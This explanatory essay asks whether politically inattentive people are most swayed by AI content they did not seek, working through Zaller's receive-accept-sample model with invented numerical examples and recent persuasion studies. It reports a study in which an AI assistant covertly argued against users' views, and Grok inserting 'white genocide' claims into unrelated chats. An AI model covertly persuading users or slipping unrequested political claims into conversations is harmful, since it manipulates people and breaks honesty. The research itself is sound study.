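# Are politically inattentive people the most persuadable audience for AI content they did not choose?

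## Politically inattentive people and AI content they did not choose

Politically inattentive people have little political awareness, meaning that they pay little attention to politics and understand little of what they encounter there. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argued that such people seldom receive political messages but accept the ones they do receive more readily than attentive people, because they know too little to see reasons to reject them. Research on media choice adds that people who find politics dull can nearly always watch or read something else. If both are right, political messages are least likely to reach the people they would most easily persuade.

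Artificial intelligence may be making politically inattentive people easier to reach. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links, social media feeds carry AI-made pictures and videos, and a popular messaging app includes a chatbot that users cannot remove. Some of this unrequested content is political, and some of the people who see it have avoided politics for years. Their exposure to it doesn't establish that it changes their minds, or that it persuades them more than it persuades other people.

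### What political awareness is, and what it is not

Political awareness requires both attention and understanding, so someone who leaves the news on all day but takes in none of it is not politically aware. Researchers usually measure awareness with neutral factual questions, such as which party controls the Senate. In the book's *Measures appendix*, Zaller also lists participation, interest, media use and education as measures. He notes that scholars did not agree on which measure was best, and warns that the effects a researcher finds can depend greatly on the choice. Labels such as "less educated" or "undecided" are not interchangeable with "politically unaware", because each describes a different set of people.

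Education is the most common substitute for a measure of political attention. In 2024 the polling firm YouGov gave Americans a 23-question test of political knowledge. Registered voters who said they followed politics only now and then or hardly at all, about a fifth of the total, averaged 54%, compared with 72% for all registered voters. How closely people followed political news predicted their scores better than their education did. But education is also related to political knowledge. Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, a Pew Research Center report, sorted US adults into four groups by how they take part in public life and tested them on four political facts. Among "Spectators", who follow the news but otherwise mostly stay on the sidelines, 67% of college graduates answered all four correctly, compared with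 46% of those with only a high school diploma. The two groups' results overlap enough that education is only a rough guide to what a person knows.

Turnout is also a poor stand-in for political attention. The least engaged group in the Pew report, the "Outsiders", makes up 31% of adults, and 41% of them say they voted in 2024. About half of the Spectators say they did not vote, although 84% follow national news at least somewhat closely. So there are many inattentive voters and many attentive non-voters. Outsiders also split fairly evenly between Republicans and Democrats, though people who lean toward neither party are much more likely than partisans to be Outsiders.

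YouGov found that from April 2023 to the summer of 2024, an average of 36% of disengaged voters backed Joe Biden and 40% backed Donald Trump, so roughly three in four had a candidate rather than being undecided. But their support swung more than that of other voters, which is consistent with the idea that they are easier to sway.

Shearer and colleagues report that when Outsiders miss a question, they mostly say they are not sure; on no question did more than 10% of any group pick a wrong answer. Most Outsiders (59%) know which party controls the Senate. People who know little about politics can also hold firm opinions, so someone who could not name the Senate majority may still be very hard to persuade on property tax. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) conceded that his 1992 book had neglected opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes.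 He now thought that many citizens relate to politics through a single issue, their group's interests or their own finances.

### Seeking, being assigned and not choosing

People meet political content from AI in three quite different situations, and most of the experimental evidence comes from only one of them.

Some people seek out political advice from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat, by the voter's own account, who asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how best to use a vote for mayor to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports on other voters who had AI research their ballots that autumn. This is a form of selective exposure, which means choosing which media to see and includes avoiding politics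 altogether.

Inattentive people probably seldom ask chatbots about politics. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Among voters undecided on the race for Congress, the figure was 9%, and these voters were also less likely to use each of the other sources the pollsters asked about. The poll is only a hint about inattentive people, because being undecided is not the same as being inattentive, as the YouGov figures show.

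In most experiments, researchers randomly assign participants a message they did not seek out and cannot avoid. Political scientists call this design forced exposure. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recruited people through Prolific, a service that supplies paid survey participants. Those assigned to the topic of immigration either chatted with an AI that argued in favor of it, watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate doing the same, or watched a nonpolitical video. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also assigned each participant a political issue at random. They measured the person's attitude on a scale from 0 to 100, provided an AI conversation or a written AI message, and measured the attitude again immediately afterward.

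Forced exposure is a good way to measure how far a message moves the people who receive it, but it cannot show who would have received it otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the difference this makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a working AI assistant. For some of them, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely people's answers vary), while a single assigned conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered a mention of basic income.

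The remaining situation is unchosen exposure, in which people encounter content in everyday life without seeking it. A default AI channel is a product that causes such exposure by showing AI content unless the user avoids it. These channels come in three main kinds.

- **Search summary.** Someone types "minimum wage" to check a pay slip and finds a paragraph of AI text above the links. In its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google calls these summaries a core feature that users cannot turn off, though they can pick a "Web" filter after each search.
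- **Feed.** Someone opens an app for football clips and scrolls into an AI-made video that mocks a governor.
- **Built-in assistant.** Someone looks up a friend's name in WhatsApp and gets suggestions from Meta AI, as the trade magazine Computing described in *Meta rolls out AI on WhatsApp in Europe*. WhatsApp calls the feature "entirely optional", but users cannot remove it from the app, as the BBC reported in *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*.

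These channels differ in how much they let the user choose, which matters a lot for inattentive people. A feed's ranking software picks the subject, so it can show a political video to someone who has never searched for politics. Google adds a summary to search results, but the user picks the subject, so a person who never types a political question will rarely get a political answer. Meta AI's button appears in WhatsApp unasked, but whoever taps it still decides what to talk about. Reception also requires a person to take in what the content on the screen says, and plenty of people scroll past the search summary.

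### Persuasion, slant and information

Unchosen content need not be persuasive, and most AI content is neither political nor written to persuade anyone. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Users started those conversations, so the figure is weak evidence about what people see in feeds. According to the same article, Facebook executives used to say that political content was about 6% of what users saw. Its author, a former adviser to Facebook, responds that a small share of such a large volume of content can still shape elections. That may be true, but most of the AI content people see by default is not about politics.

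Political AI content may or may not be meant to change minds. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues built is a clear case of deliberate persuasion, since they instructed it to argue. They had in mind a real episode from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. They worry that a company could do something similar on purpose, and more subtly, by changing a few lines of a chatbot's instructions.

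Unintended slant is content that favors one side without anyone meaning it to, for instance when a summary happens to dwell on a policy's harms. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health issues, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation toward the side the summary favored. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who were less familiar with the issue, as one would expect if knowledge makes people harder to persuade. For summaries that stressed harms, familiarity made no clear difference to attitudes. However, familiarity with one health topic is only a rough substitute for political awareness. The researchers also chose the slant and assigned people to see it, so the experiment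 could not measure how often real summaries lean one way.

Some AI content is plain information, such as the date of an election or the meaning of "tariff". Nearly half of the political requests in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Information also changes opinions. Someone who learns what a bill would cost may turn against it. Wrong information can do harm even when no one is trying to persuade. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published the day before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

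The distinction matters for elections because persuasion and a steady slant push many people in the same direction, so small shifts add up, whereas accurate information moves people according to their own interests and values, so much of the movement may cancel out.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for worrying about inattentive people runs as follows.

1. Politically inattentive people rarely receive political messages.
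2. They accept the messages they do receive more readily than attentive people do.
3. Where people can choose their media, inattentive people choose something other than politics, and this keeps messages away from them.
4. Default AI channels show content that nobody chose, and so bypass that choice.
5. Therefore default AI channels change the opinions of politically inattentive people most.

Premises 1 and 2 come from Zaller's receive-accept-sample model, in which people receive messages, accept or reject them, and later answer questions using whichever accepted ideas come to mind. Premise 1 is safer. In the Pew survey, 41% of Outsiders followed national news at least somewhat closely, about half the rate among Spectators. Premise 2 is more contested. Some studies of election campaigns found the largest effects among the least aware, some found them among the more aware, and others found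 no difference. The cleanest tests are experiments that give the same message to people at every level of awareness.

Evidence for premise 3 comes from research on cable television and the early internet. The political scientist Markus Prior surveyed 2,358 US residents and found that as media choice grows, people's preference for news or entertainment better predicts who knows about politics and who votes. Arceneaux and Johnson gave participants a remote control in some of their experiments, and concluded in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* that the people partisan news would sway most are also the most likely to avoid it.

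Data on who sees AI summaries, feeds and assistants can settle much of premise 4. The potential audience is large, since 62% of the voters polled for *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. But premise 4 is about content in general, and the conclusion requires that people see political content.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because content that people meet in passing may be too weak to move anyone much. Velez and colleagues estimated that among people whom their covert assistant did reach with an argument, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. They suggest that a brief mention in a chat about something else is a much weaker dose. Experiments that follow people for weeks, or track how they vote, are needed to show whether even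 a small shift lasts long enough to matter.

Calling inattentive people the most persuadable audience also means comparing them with attentive people, who use the same search engines and feeds. Attentive people presumably search for politics more often, and so see more political summaries. The conclusion would hold only if inattentive people were enough easier to persuade to offset their lower exposure.

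## How the receive-accept-sample model predicts who changes their mind

Inattentive people seldom receive political messages (premise 1), which protects them from persuasion, but they readily accept the messages they do receive (premise 2), which leaves them open to it. Zaller's receive-accept-sample model combines these two tendencies to predict who changes their mind. The prediction varies with the message, but for many messages it is moderately attentive people, who follow politics a little.

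### The four axioms

Zaller built the model on four assumptions, which he called axioms. A one-page summary, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, reproduces them from the 1992 book.

Under the reception axiom, the more a person engages mentally with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. For example, someone who follows the budget debate will hear the case against a new tariff several times, while someone who ignores the debate may never hear it.

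Under the resistance axiom, which concerns acceptance, people resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions (stable leanings such as party loyalty or values) only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Suppose a lifelong Republican hears an argument for a carbon tax. She has a reason to be suspicious if she knows that most Republican politicians oppose the tax, but otherwise the argument may simply sound sensible. *How to Change Public Opinion* (Taylor, 2015) quotes Zaller's conclusion that people too poorly informed to notice such cues "tend to uncritically accept whatever ideas they encounter". Premise 2 therefore requires only that inattentive people lack this kind of information, not that they are gullible by temperament.

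The accessibility and response axioms describe how people answer survey questions. A consideration is any reason or impression that could tilt a person's view of an issue. The more recently someone has thought about a consideration, the faster it comes to mind, and people answer by averaging across the considerations that have come to mind. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people have conflicting views on most issues and answer with whatever comes to mind at the moment. That would explain why the same person often gives different answers to the same question a few months apart.

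In *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, a chapter of the 1992 book, Zaller treats attitude change as a lasting shift in the mix of considerations in someone's mind, not a conversion. The shift alters how likely they are to answer one way or the other. Suppose that people answer from a single consideration drawn at random. If someone with one reason to oppose a tariff accepts one reason to support it, their chance of supporting it rises from zero to a half. If they had nine reasons to oppose it, the same new reason would raise their chance only to a tenth. Zaller called this effect inertial resistance. Inattentive people usually hold fewer considerations, so the model gives another reason to expect them to be easier to persuade.

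The central idea is older than the model. In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire argued that a trait such as intelligence can help people both take in a message and resist it, so people with a moderate amount of it may be the easiest to influence. In 1962 the political scientist Philip Converse had already applied similar reasoning to elections. As Zaller explained in *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990), Converse thought that moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest for a campaign to persuade, because they pay enough attention to encounter many of its messages but lack the sophistication to resist them.

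### Multiplying reception by acceptance

A message changes someone's mind only if the person both receives it and accepts it. Zaller therefore multiplied two probabilities, in an equation that Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, reproduces from the book:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance | reception)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that a person accepts the message once they have received it.

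In his statistical work Zaller gave both probabilities the shape of logistic curves, which are S-shaped and stay between 0 and 1. For a group of people who all lean against the message, a simplified version is:

P(reception) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁W)))

P(acceptance | reception) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ − b₁W)))

W is a person's political awareness, with 0 as the middle of the scale, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The term a₀ is the intensity of the message, meaning how loudly and often it circulates, and raising it raises everyone's chance of reception. The coefficient a₁ is how steeply reception rises with awareness. The term b₀ is how acceptable the message is to someone of middling awareness, and b₁ is how steeply acceptance falls as awareness rises. *Zaller–Deffuant model of mass opinion* (2009) points out that researchers estimate such numbers separately for each issue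 from poll results.

This invented example combines the curves for three groups with low, middle and high awareness (W = −1, 0 and 1), all leaning against the message. The parameters are a₀ = 0, a₁ = 2.2, b₀ = −0.4 and b₁ = 1.8.

| | Low awareness | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | .10 | .50 | .90 |
| Acceptance once received | .80 | .40 | .10 |
| Change (reception × acceptance) | .08 | .20 | .09 |

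The middle group is the most likely to change its mind. Its members are half as likely as the low group to accept a message they receive, but five times as likely to receive it. The high group nearly always receives the message but rarely accepts it. The chance of changing one's mind therefore rises with awareness and then falls. With the same gap in reception, the low group would change more than the middle group only if its members were more than five times as likely to accept a message they received.

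In a forced-exposure study, almost everyone receives the message, so reception is close to 1 and the three groups would change at rates of roughly .80, .40 and .10. A researcher would correctly report that the least aware participants changed their minds most, even though the same message would change them least outside the laboratory.

The hump also depends on the message running against people's leanings. When a message fits them, attentive people have no reason to resist it. If all three groups accepted at a rate of .80, their chances of change would be .08, .40 and .72, so the most aware would move most. Zaller expected this pattern when political leaders agree, writing in a passage that Taylor quotes that the most aware members of the public then reflect the consensus most strongly. So even on Zaller's account, inattentive people are more likely to accept a message they receive only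 when better-informed people with the same leanings would reject it.

### Faint and intense messages

Changing only the intensity of the message, and leaving every other number in the example alone, changes which group moves most.

| Message | Reception: low, middle, high | Change: low, middle, high | Who moves most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint (a₀ = −2.2) | .01, .10, .50 | .01, .04, .05 | High awareness |
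| Ordinary (a₀ = 0) | .10, .50, .90 | .08, .20, .09 | Middle |
| Very intense (a₀ = 4.4) | .90, .99, 1.00 | .72, .40, .10 | Low awareness |

A faint message might be a senator's objection to a clause in a trade bill, reported on a newspaper's inside pages. Hardly anyone outside the most attentive group encounters it, so most of the people who change their minds come from that group, even though its members reject the message nine times out of ten. A very intense message might be the case for a war, repeated for months on every channel. Nearly everyone receives it, so who changes their mind depends almost entirely on who is willing to accept it.

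In this example, the low-awareness group overtakes the middle group only when the message reaches about 44% of the low group and almost 88% of the middle group. Different invented numbers would move that point, but the groups would take the lead in the same order as long as awareness raises reception and lowers acceptance in this way.

Enns summarizes Zaller's prediction as being that the least aware should respond strongly to one-sided messages when learning is easy, which does not mean that inattentive people are always the most persuaded. In *Tests of the one-message model*, another chapter of the book, Zaller also considers how familiar the issue is, and tests the model on support for foreign wars, presidential approval and racial attitudes. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) explain in *The RAS Model* that on a familiar issue, even people with little awareness should be able to connect a message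 to their own values. For example, an inattentive person may not know which side of a banking bill suits them but still know what they think about abortion.

A message can be intense in this sense even if each contact with it is weak. A two-line search summary is a weak stimulus for each reader, but it is an intense message if millions of people keep seeing it. The model has no separate term for how strongly a single contact moves a person who accepts the message. The basic-income experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a passing mention and an open conversation can differ greatly in this respect.

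### Adding a channel

Raising a₀ assumes that extra exposure follows the old pattern, in which attentive people are always more likely to receive a message. A default AI channel might follow a different pattern, and the model can show how much that matters.

Let r be the chance that a person already receives the ordinary message through existing media, and c the chance that they take it in through a new channel. If the two are independent, the chance of receiving it at least once is r + c(1 − r). Suppose the new channel is a video feed that reaches half of every group, whatever their interest in politics. Or suppose it is AI answers to political questions, which reach 2% of the low group, 15% of the middle group and 40% of the high group. In both cases, acceptance stays the same as before.

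| | Low awareness | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing media only: change | .08 | .20 | .09 |
| With the feed: reception | .55 | .75 | .95 |
| With the feed: change | .44 | .30 | .095 |
| With political answers: reception | .118 | .575 | .94 |
| With political answers: change | .094 | .23 | .094 |

With the feed, the low-awareness group goes from changing least to changing most. With the political answers, the original hump is almost unchanged. The message and the people are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the channel's reach varies with awareness.

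The claim about default AI channels is about how much change they add, which is different from the total change in each group. The feed adds .36 in the low group, .10 in the middle and .005 in the high, while the political answers add about .014, .03 and .004. A small difference in reach can change which group the political answers affect most. If they reached 5% of the low group instead of 2%, they would add .036 there, more than in the middle group, although the low group would still change far less in total (.116 against .23). A channel can therefore have its largest effect on inattentive people even though they remain harder to reach than anyone else.

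Even if premise 2 were false, the feed would have a larger effect on less attentive people. If every group accepted the message at the same rate, .40, the feed would add .18 in the low group, .10 in the middle and .02 in the high, because most people in the high group would already have received the message elsewhere. This difference would disappear if the message appeared only in the feed, because equal reach and equal acceptance would then produce the same change, .20, in every group.

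At least two of the example's assumptions favor the worry about AI. The first is that half of the people who avoid politics would take in a political video rather than scroll past it, which is far from obvious. The second is that exposure to the feed is independent of exposure to existing media. People who skip political news on television probably skip some of it on their phones too, so a real feed may reach the fewest people in the group where it has the most room to change minds. The acceptance rates are also assumptions, and they rely on premise 2, which is contested.

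### Two opposing messages

Most political arguments are contested. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to citizens who face two opposing flows of communication, either or both of which may affect them. The relative intensity of the flows varies over time, and people differ in how much attention they pay and what they value.

In another invented example, a government's loud case for a war reaches .50, .90 and .99 of the low-, middle- and high-awareness groups. Its critics' quieter case against the war reaches .10, .50 and .90. Each group contains hawks, who lean toward military force, and doves, who lean away from it. People in every group accept messages that suit their leanings at a rate of .80. They accept messages that don't at the earlier rates of .80, .40 and .10, which fall as awareness rises because people with little awareness do not notice the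 mismatch.

| Average considerations accepted | Low awareness | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doves, for the war | .40 | .36 | .10 |
| Doves, against the war | .08 | .40 | .72 |
| Doves, balance | +.32 | −.04 | −.62 |
| Hawks, for the war | .40 | .72 | .79 |
| Hawks, against the war | .08 | .20 | .09 |
| Hawks, balance | +.32 | +.52 | +.70 |

Inattentive hawks and doves both end up leaning mildly toward the war, because they hear almost only the government's louder message and can't tell whether it fits their values. The most attentive hawks and doves move far apart. If the critics later become as loud as the government, inattentive people of both kinds stop leaning either way, while attentive people stay divided.

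Zaller found a pattern of this kind in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In the passage that Enns quotes, the least informed people, hawks and doves alike, are late to support the war and late to respond to the case against it. Moderately aware people on both sides come to support the war as the case for it grows louder, then begin to abandon it once the opposing message is loud enough to reach them.

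In *Bringing Converse Back In*, Zaller argued that a campaign consists of several messages, some of which reach far more of the electorate than others. This helps explain why long-serving members of the US House of Representatives win huge majorities against weak challengers but cannot sustain them against serious ones. Even inattentive voters of the other party hear about a member's name and good works, but they don't hear a weak challenger's criticisms. A well-funded challenger can get those criticisms to the same voters.

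Under the two-message model, inattentive people change their opinions when the messages that reach them favor one side. An AI summary or feed that presented both sides equally strongly would leave their opinions about the same on balance, however readily they accepted each argument. A one-sided summary or feed would shift their opinions, and they would be less likely than attentive people to have seen the opposing arguments elsewhere.

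### Objections to the model

One criticism of the model is that it is too hard to disprove. Dobrzynska and Blais applied it to the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. The debate was intense, which should have brought the messages to nearly everyone, but the agreement was new and technical, which should have made it hard for inattentive voters to connect the messages to their values. Dobrzynska and Blais therefore expected awareness to matter a good deal for how people formed their opinions, but their results gave the model little support. They conceded that a defender could make the model fit these results by describing the campaign differently, and they regarded this as the deeper problem. If nobody can say in advance how intense or familiar an issue is, almost any result will fit some version of the model.

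The objection is strong against studies that infer a message's intensity from the pattern of opinion change they are trying to explain, but weaker where researchers can measure reach directly. Before looking at opinions, they could use a platform's records and a short quiz to establish how many people in each awareness group saw and understood a particular AI summary. *A Formal Theory of Public Opinion* (Diermeier and Schnabel, 2025) built a mathematical theory on the 1992 book and showed that it accounts for several of the patterns Zaller had identified. The derivation is rigorous, but it still needs realistic values for its terms.

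Enns disputes the model's treatment of reception, arguing that opinions depend on the proportion of opposing messages a person receives rather than the number. Suppose that 20 liberal and 10 conservative messages are in circulation. An attentive person who receives 90% of them gets 18 liberal and 9 conservative messages, while an inattentive person who receives 10% gets 2 and 1. Both mixes are two-thirds liberal. If the mix in circulation shifts, it shifts for both people, so their opinions should move together. Enns adds that people don't need to remember facts for this to happen. Someone who forgets the name of a dead militant leader can still come away with the impression that the war is going better.

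To test this, Enns used 41 Gallup surveys from 1965 to 1975 that asked whether people approved of the president's handling of Vietnam. Approval among people with only an elementary education closely tracked approval among people who had been to college (a correlation of .87), with no sign of the delay Zaller had described. Zaller had only four surveys, each two years apart, so Enns could see the timing much better. But Enns used education as a rough substitute for awareness, and approving of a president's handling of a war is not the same as supporting the war. People at every level of education could also have been reacting to mounting casualties, which anyone with a relative or neighbor in the army would have known about.

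Even if Enns is right, inattentive people could still be vulnerable to a new channel. Suppose a feed shows each person in his example three extra conservative messages. The attentive person's mix falls from two-thirds liberal to 60% (18 liberal messages and 12 conservative), while the inattentive person's falls from two-thirds to one-third (2 liberal and 4 conservative). Each additional message shifts the mix more for someone who receives fewer. In Enns's account, inattentive people are protected because their small sample of messages resembles everyone else's, and a feed that chooses different content for each user could end that resemblance.

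Other critics think the model gives too little weight to the content of messages. It describes a message only by its intensity and familiarity, and whether a person accepts it depends on whether they recognize that it clashes with their leanings. On this model, two equally intense arguments for the same policy from the same party should have the same effect, even if one is well supported by evidence and the other is nonsense. But an attentive Democrat might accept a Republican argument because it is good. This is compatible with the finding that well-informed partisans defect less often, since they may be treating their party's position as one reason among several rather than obeying it.

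In his 2012 reassessment of the book, Zaller responded to a related objection from the political scientist Cindy Kam. She doubted that engaged citizens just respond passively to a message's partisan coloring, citing evidence that people can actively think through what they hear. Zaller replied that people can think for themselves about politics but seldom do so on a scale that matters. He cited 2008 survey data on the best-informed quarter of registered voters. Among those who did not support higher taxes on the rich, 73% wanted limits on abortion, compared with 16% of those who did support the taxes. Because the two issues are not logically connected, Zaller suspected that people were adopting their party's positions on both. He acknowledged that they could also have reached similar conclusions by reasoning from their own values.

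If Zaller's suspicion is correct, the best-informed people resist the other side but follow their own, so an AI message that seems to come from their side could move them easily. Much AI content has no party label. Attentive readers may recognize a familiar Republican or Democratic argument in an unsigned summary, but on a new issue they may be no better than anyone else at telling which side an argument favors. The gap in acceptance between attentive and inattentive readers would then shrink.

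Zaller still considered the core of the model sound, but he revised most of what surrounded it. He no longer saw experts as the main source of new party policies, and he gave interest groups and activists a larger role. He also accepted that the public partly influences its leaders. In 1963, for instance, President Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls showed that the public had no deep commitment to preventing this. When politicians fit their message to what they expect the public to want, later agreement between them and the public makes persuasion look stronger than it was. Zaller was also troubled by research suggesting that partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote.

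Zaller's original model also leaves out most of what people learn from one another. *Zaller–Deffuant model of mass opinion* adds interaction between citizens to the flow of messages from the media. An inattentive person who never sees an AI video might still hear its claim from a cousin who did. *Opinion polarization in the Receipt-Accept-Sample model* (2008), a related simulation, treats awareness as the number of messages a person has received and lets it grow over time, whereas Zaller's equation takes each person's awareness as given. If a feed keeps showing politics to someone who used to avoid it, that person may gradually learn which side says what, and become easier to reach but harder to persuade.

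## Whether inattentive people accept messages more readily

In the invented examples, inattentive people are vulnerable mainly because they accept an unwelcome message at a rate of .80, compared with .10 for attentive people. Premise 2 is that real acceptance rates also fall as awareness rises. A test of this has to hold exposure fixed, so researchers give the same message to people at every level of awareness, make sure they take it in, and compare how far their opinions move. The comparison should include people whose leanings the message contradicts, because Zaller expected no extra resistance from attentive people who already agree.

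Hardly any study both measures political awareness well and controls which messages people hear. Surveys taken during election campaigns often measure awareness well but can't control exposure. Experiments control exposure, but many record only education, party or self-reported interest instead of testing what participants know about politics.

### How knowledge could help people resist

Zaller thought that people need knowledge to notice when a message conflicts with their leanings, and some evidence supports this. *Policy Polarization among Party Elites and the Significance of Political Awareness* covers several decades of American opinion on abortion, race and social welfare, during which party leaders moved apart and made it clearer which party stood for what. The clearer signals affected only well-informed citizens. This supports the idea that awareness helps people match policies to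 parties, but it doesn't show that awareness helps them reject arguments that conflict with their leanings.

Inattentive people might still resist messages as well as anyone else. One reason is that they may not follow the argument. Zaller would count that as a failure of reception, but an experimenter who shows everyone the same text and assumes they took it in will record it as a failure of acceptance. If attentive readers take in 90% of messages and accept 40% of those, while inattentive readers take in 50% and accept 72% of those, both groups change their minds 36% of the time. The experimenter would see no difference between them, even though premise 2 was true.

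Comprehension matters for AI persuasion because chatbots seem to persuade largely by supplying facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, chatbots told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Someone who knows little about tax may struggle to absorb 25 claims about it, although they can ask a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, to explain a term.

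People can also resist messages out of general distrust, which requires no political knowledge but blocks good information as well as bad. A person who believes that all politicians lie can dismiss a speech without knowing what is in it. Distrust may work the same way with AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) cites earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking with it.

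Party loyalty can also lead people to resist a message even when they know very little about politics. A Democrat only needs to see that a Republican senator wrote an article to be wary of it. The group interests that Zaller later acknowledged are just as simple to apply. A tenant can dislike a bill that would raise the rent without knowing any senator's position on it.

### Evidence from two election campaigns

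Dobrzynska and Blais tried to separate acceptance from reception in their study of Canada's 1988 free-trade election. They used a survey that reached 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. They counted voters as having received the parties' messages if those voters knew that the Conservatives wanted closer ties with the United States and that the Liberals and New Democrats did not. About half knew this, including 65% of the most aware third but 30% of the least aware third.

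They then looked only at these recipients. If Zaller was right, leanings should have predicted opinions on the trade agreement more strongly among aware voters. Leanings did predict opinions, but no more strongly among aware voters. The estimated differences were well within the margin of error and were in the opposite direction from his prediction.

By the end, awareness mattered little among recipients who leaned against the agreement. This comparison uses the fitted model's percentages for people at the bottom and top of the awareness scale.

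| | Start of campaign | End of campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Least aware: support the agreement | 68% | 2% |
| Least aware: oppose it | 28% | 87% |
| Most aware: support the agreement | 56% | 1% |
| Most aware: oppose it | 32% | 75% |

At the start of the campaign, the least aware were somewhat more likely to support an agreement that clashed with their leanings, as Zaller would predict. By election day the gap had nearly disappeared. Dobrzynska and Blais concluded that when an issue dominates a campaign, even the least aware people who get the messages can tell which ones fit their leanings. They added that Paul Goren's 2004 analysis of thirteen other cases was broadly consistent with this.

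However, Dobrzynska and Blais's definition of reception weakens their test. They counted voters as recipients only if the voters knew where the parties stood, which is the knowledge Zaller thought people need to resist a message. They therefore excluded the voters who should have been easiest to persuade, those who had heard an argument for free trade without knowing whose it was. Their result is good evidence that inattentive people can use a party's position once they know it, but much weaker evidence about people who read an unsigned paragraph on a screen.

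Evidence from the United States seems more favorable to premise 2. Interviewers for the National Annenberg Election Survey questioned the same Americans before and after the 2004 presidential election and rated how well informed each person seemed. Opinions shifted at every level of awareness, but they shifted most among the least aware. The campaign's effects on priming, or how much weight an issue carries when people choose a candidate, followed the reverse pattern. Issues such as gay marriage gained weight among more aware voters but little or none among the least aware.

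This difference may explain some of the disagreement in earlier research on campaigns. Researchers studied learning, priming and persuasion all as "campaign effects", but awareness may increase one and reduce another. An inattentive voter could form a new opinion of the Iraq war during a campaign and still not base their vote on it.

The 2004 survey still can't isolate acceptance, because nobody controlled which messages people received. Presidential campaigns are among the most intense forms of political communication, so even inattentive people would have received many messages. The least aware people also gave less consistent answers, and people who answer inconsistently will seem to change their minds even if nothing has persuaded them. But random changes should mostly cancel out in a group's average, and the averages also moved most among the least aware. Some of the movement may have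 come from people adjusting their opinions to match a candidate they already liked.

### Experiments that give everyone the same message

In experiments, researchers know who saw the message, and most experiments find that different kinds of people respond alike. Coppock (2019) argued in *Persuasion in Parallel* that persuasive information generally moves people's views in the same direction and by about the same amount. The typical change is small, about five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. He found similar changes among young and old, Black and white, men and women, Democrats and Republicans, and people with more and less education.

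That list does not include political awareness, and education is only a rough guide to it. The closest comparison is an experiment by Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby. Some participants read a 1,000-word newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. The researchers ran the experiment once with about 1,000 online workers and once with policy professionals, such as journalists, lawyers and political staff in Washington. In both samples, Democrats and Republicans who had read the article favored a flat tax more than those who had not, by half a point to a full point on a seven-point scale.

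If Zaller's account is right, the policy professionals should have resisted the argument. They follow politics for a living, and the Democrats among them almost certainly recognized it as Republican. The two parties were also much further apart among the professionals (about 2.5 points) than among the online workers (just over one point), which suggests that the professionals knew their own side's position well. Yet the article still changed their opinions. This is only one article on one subject, and policy professionals differ from online workers in many ways besides awareness, but the result is some evidence against the claim that knowledge protects people from persuasion.

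Coppock suggests that people can dislike a message and still be persuaded by it, which could explain how they notice a conflict and still change their minds. Researchers sometimes confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it when they write that people "reject" evidence. An attentive Democrat might think Paul's article was dreadful and still become slightly less hostile to a flat tax. If that is common, awareness could make people angrier at opposing arguments without making them much harder to persuade.

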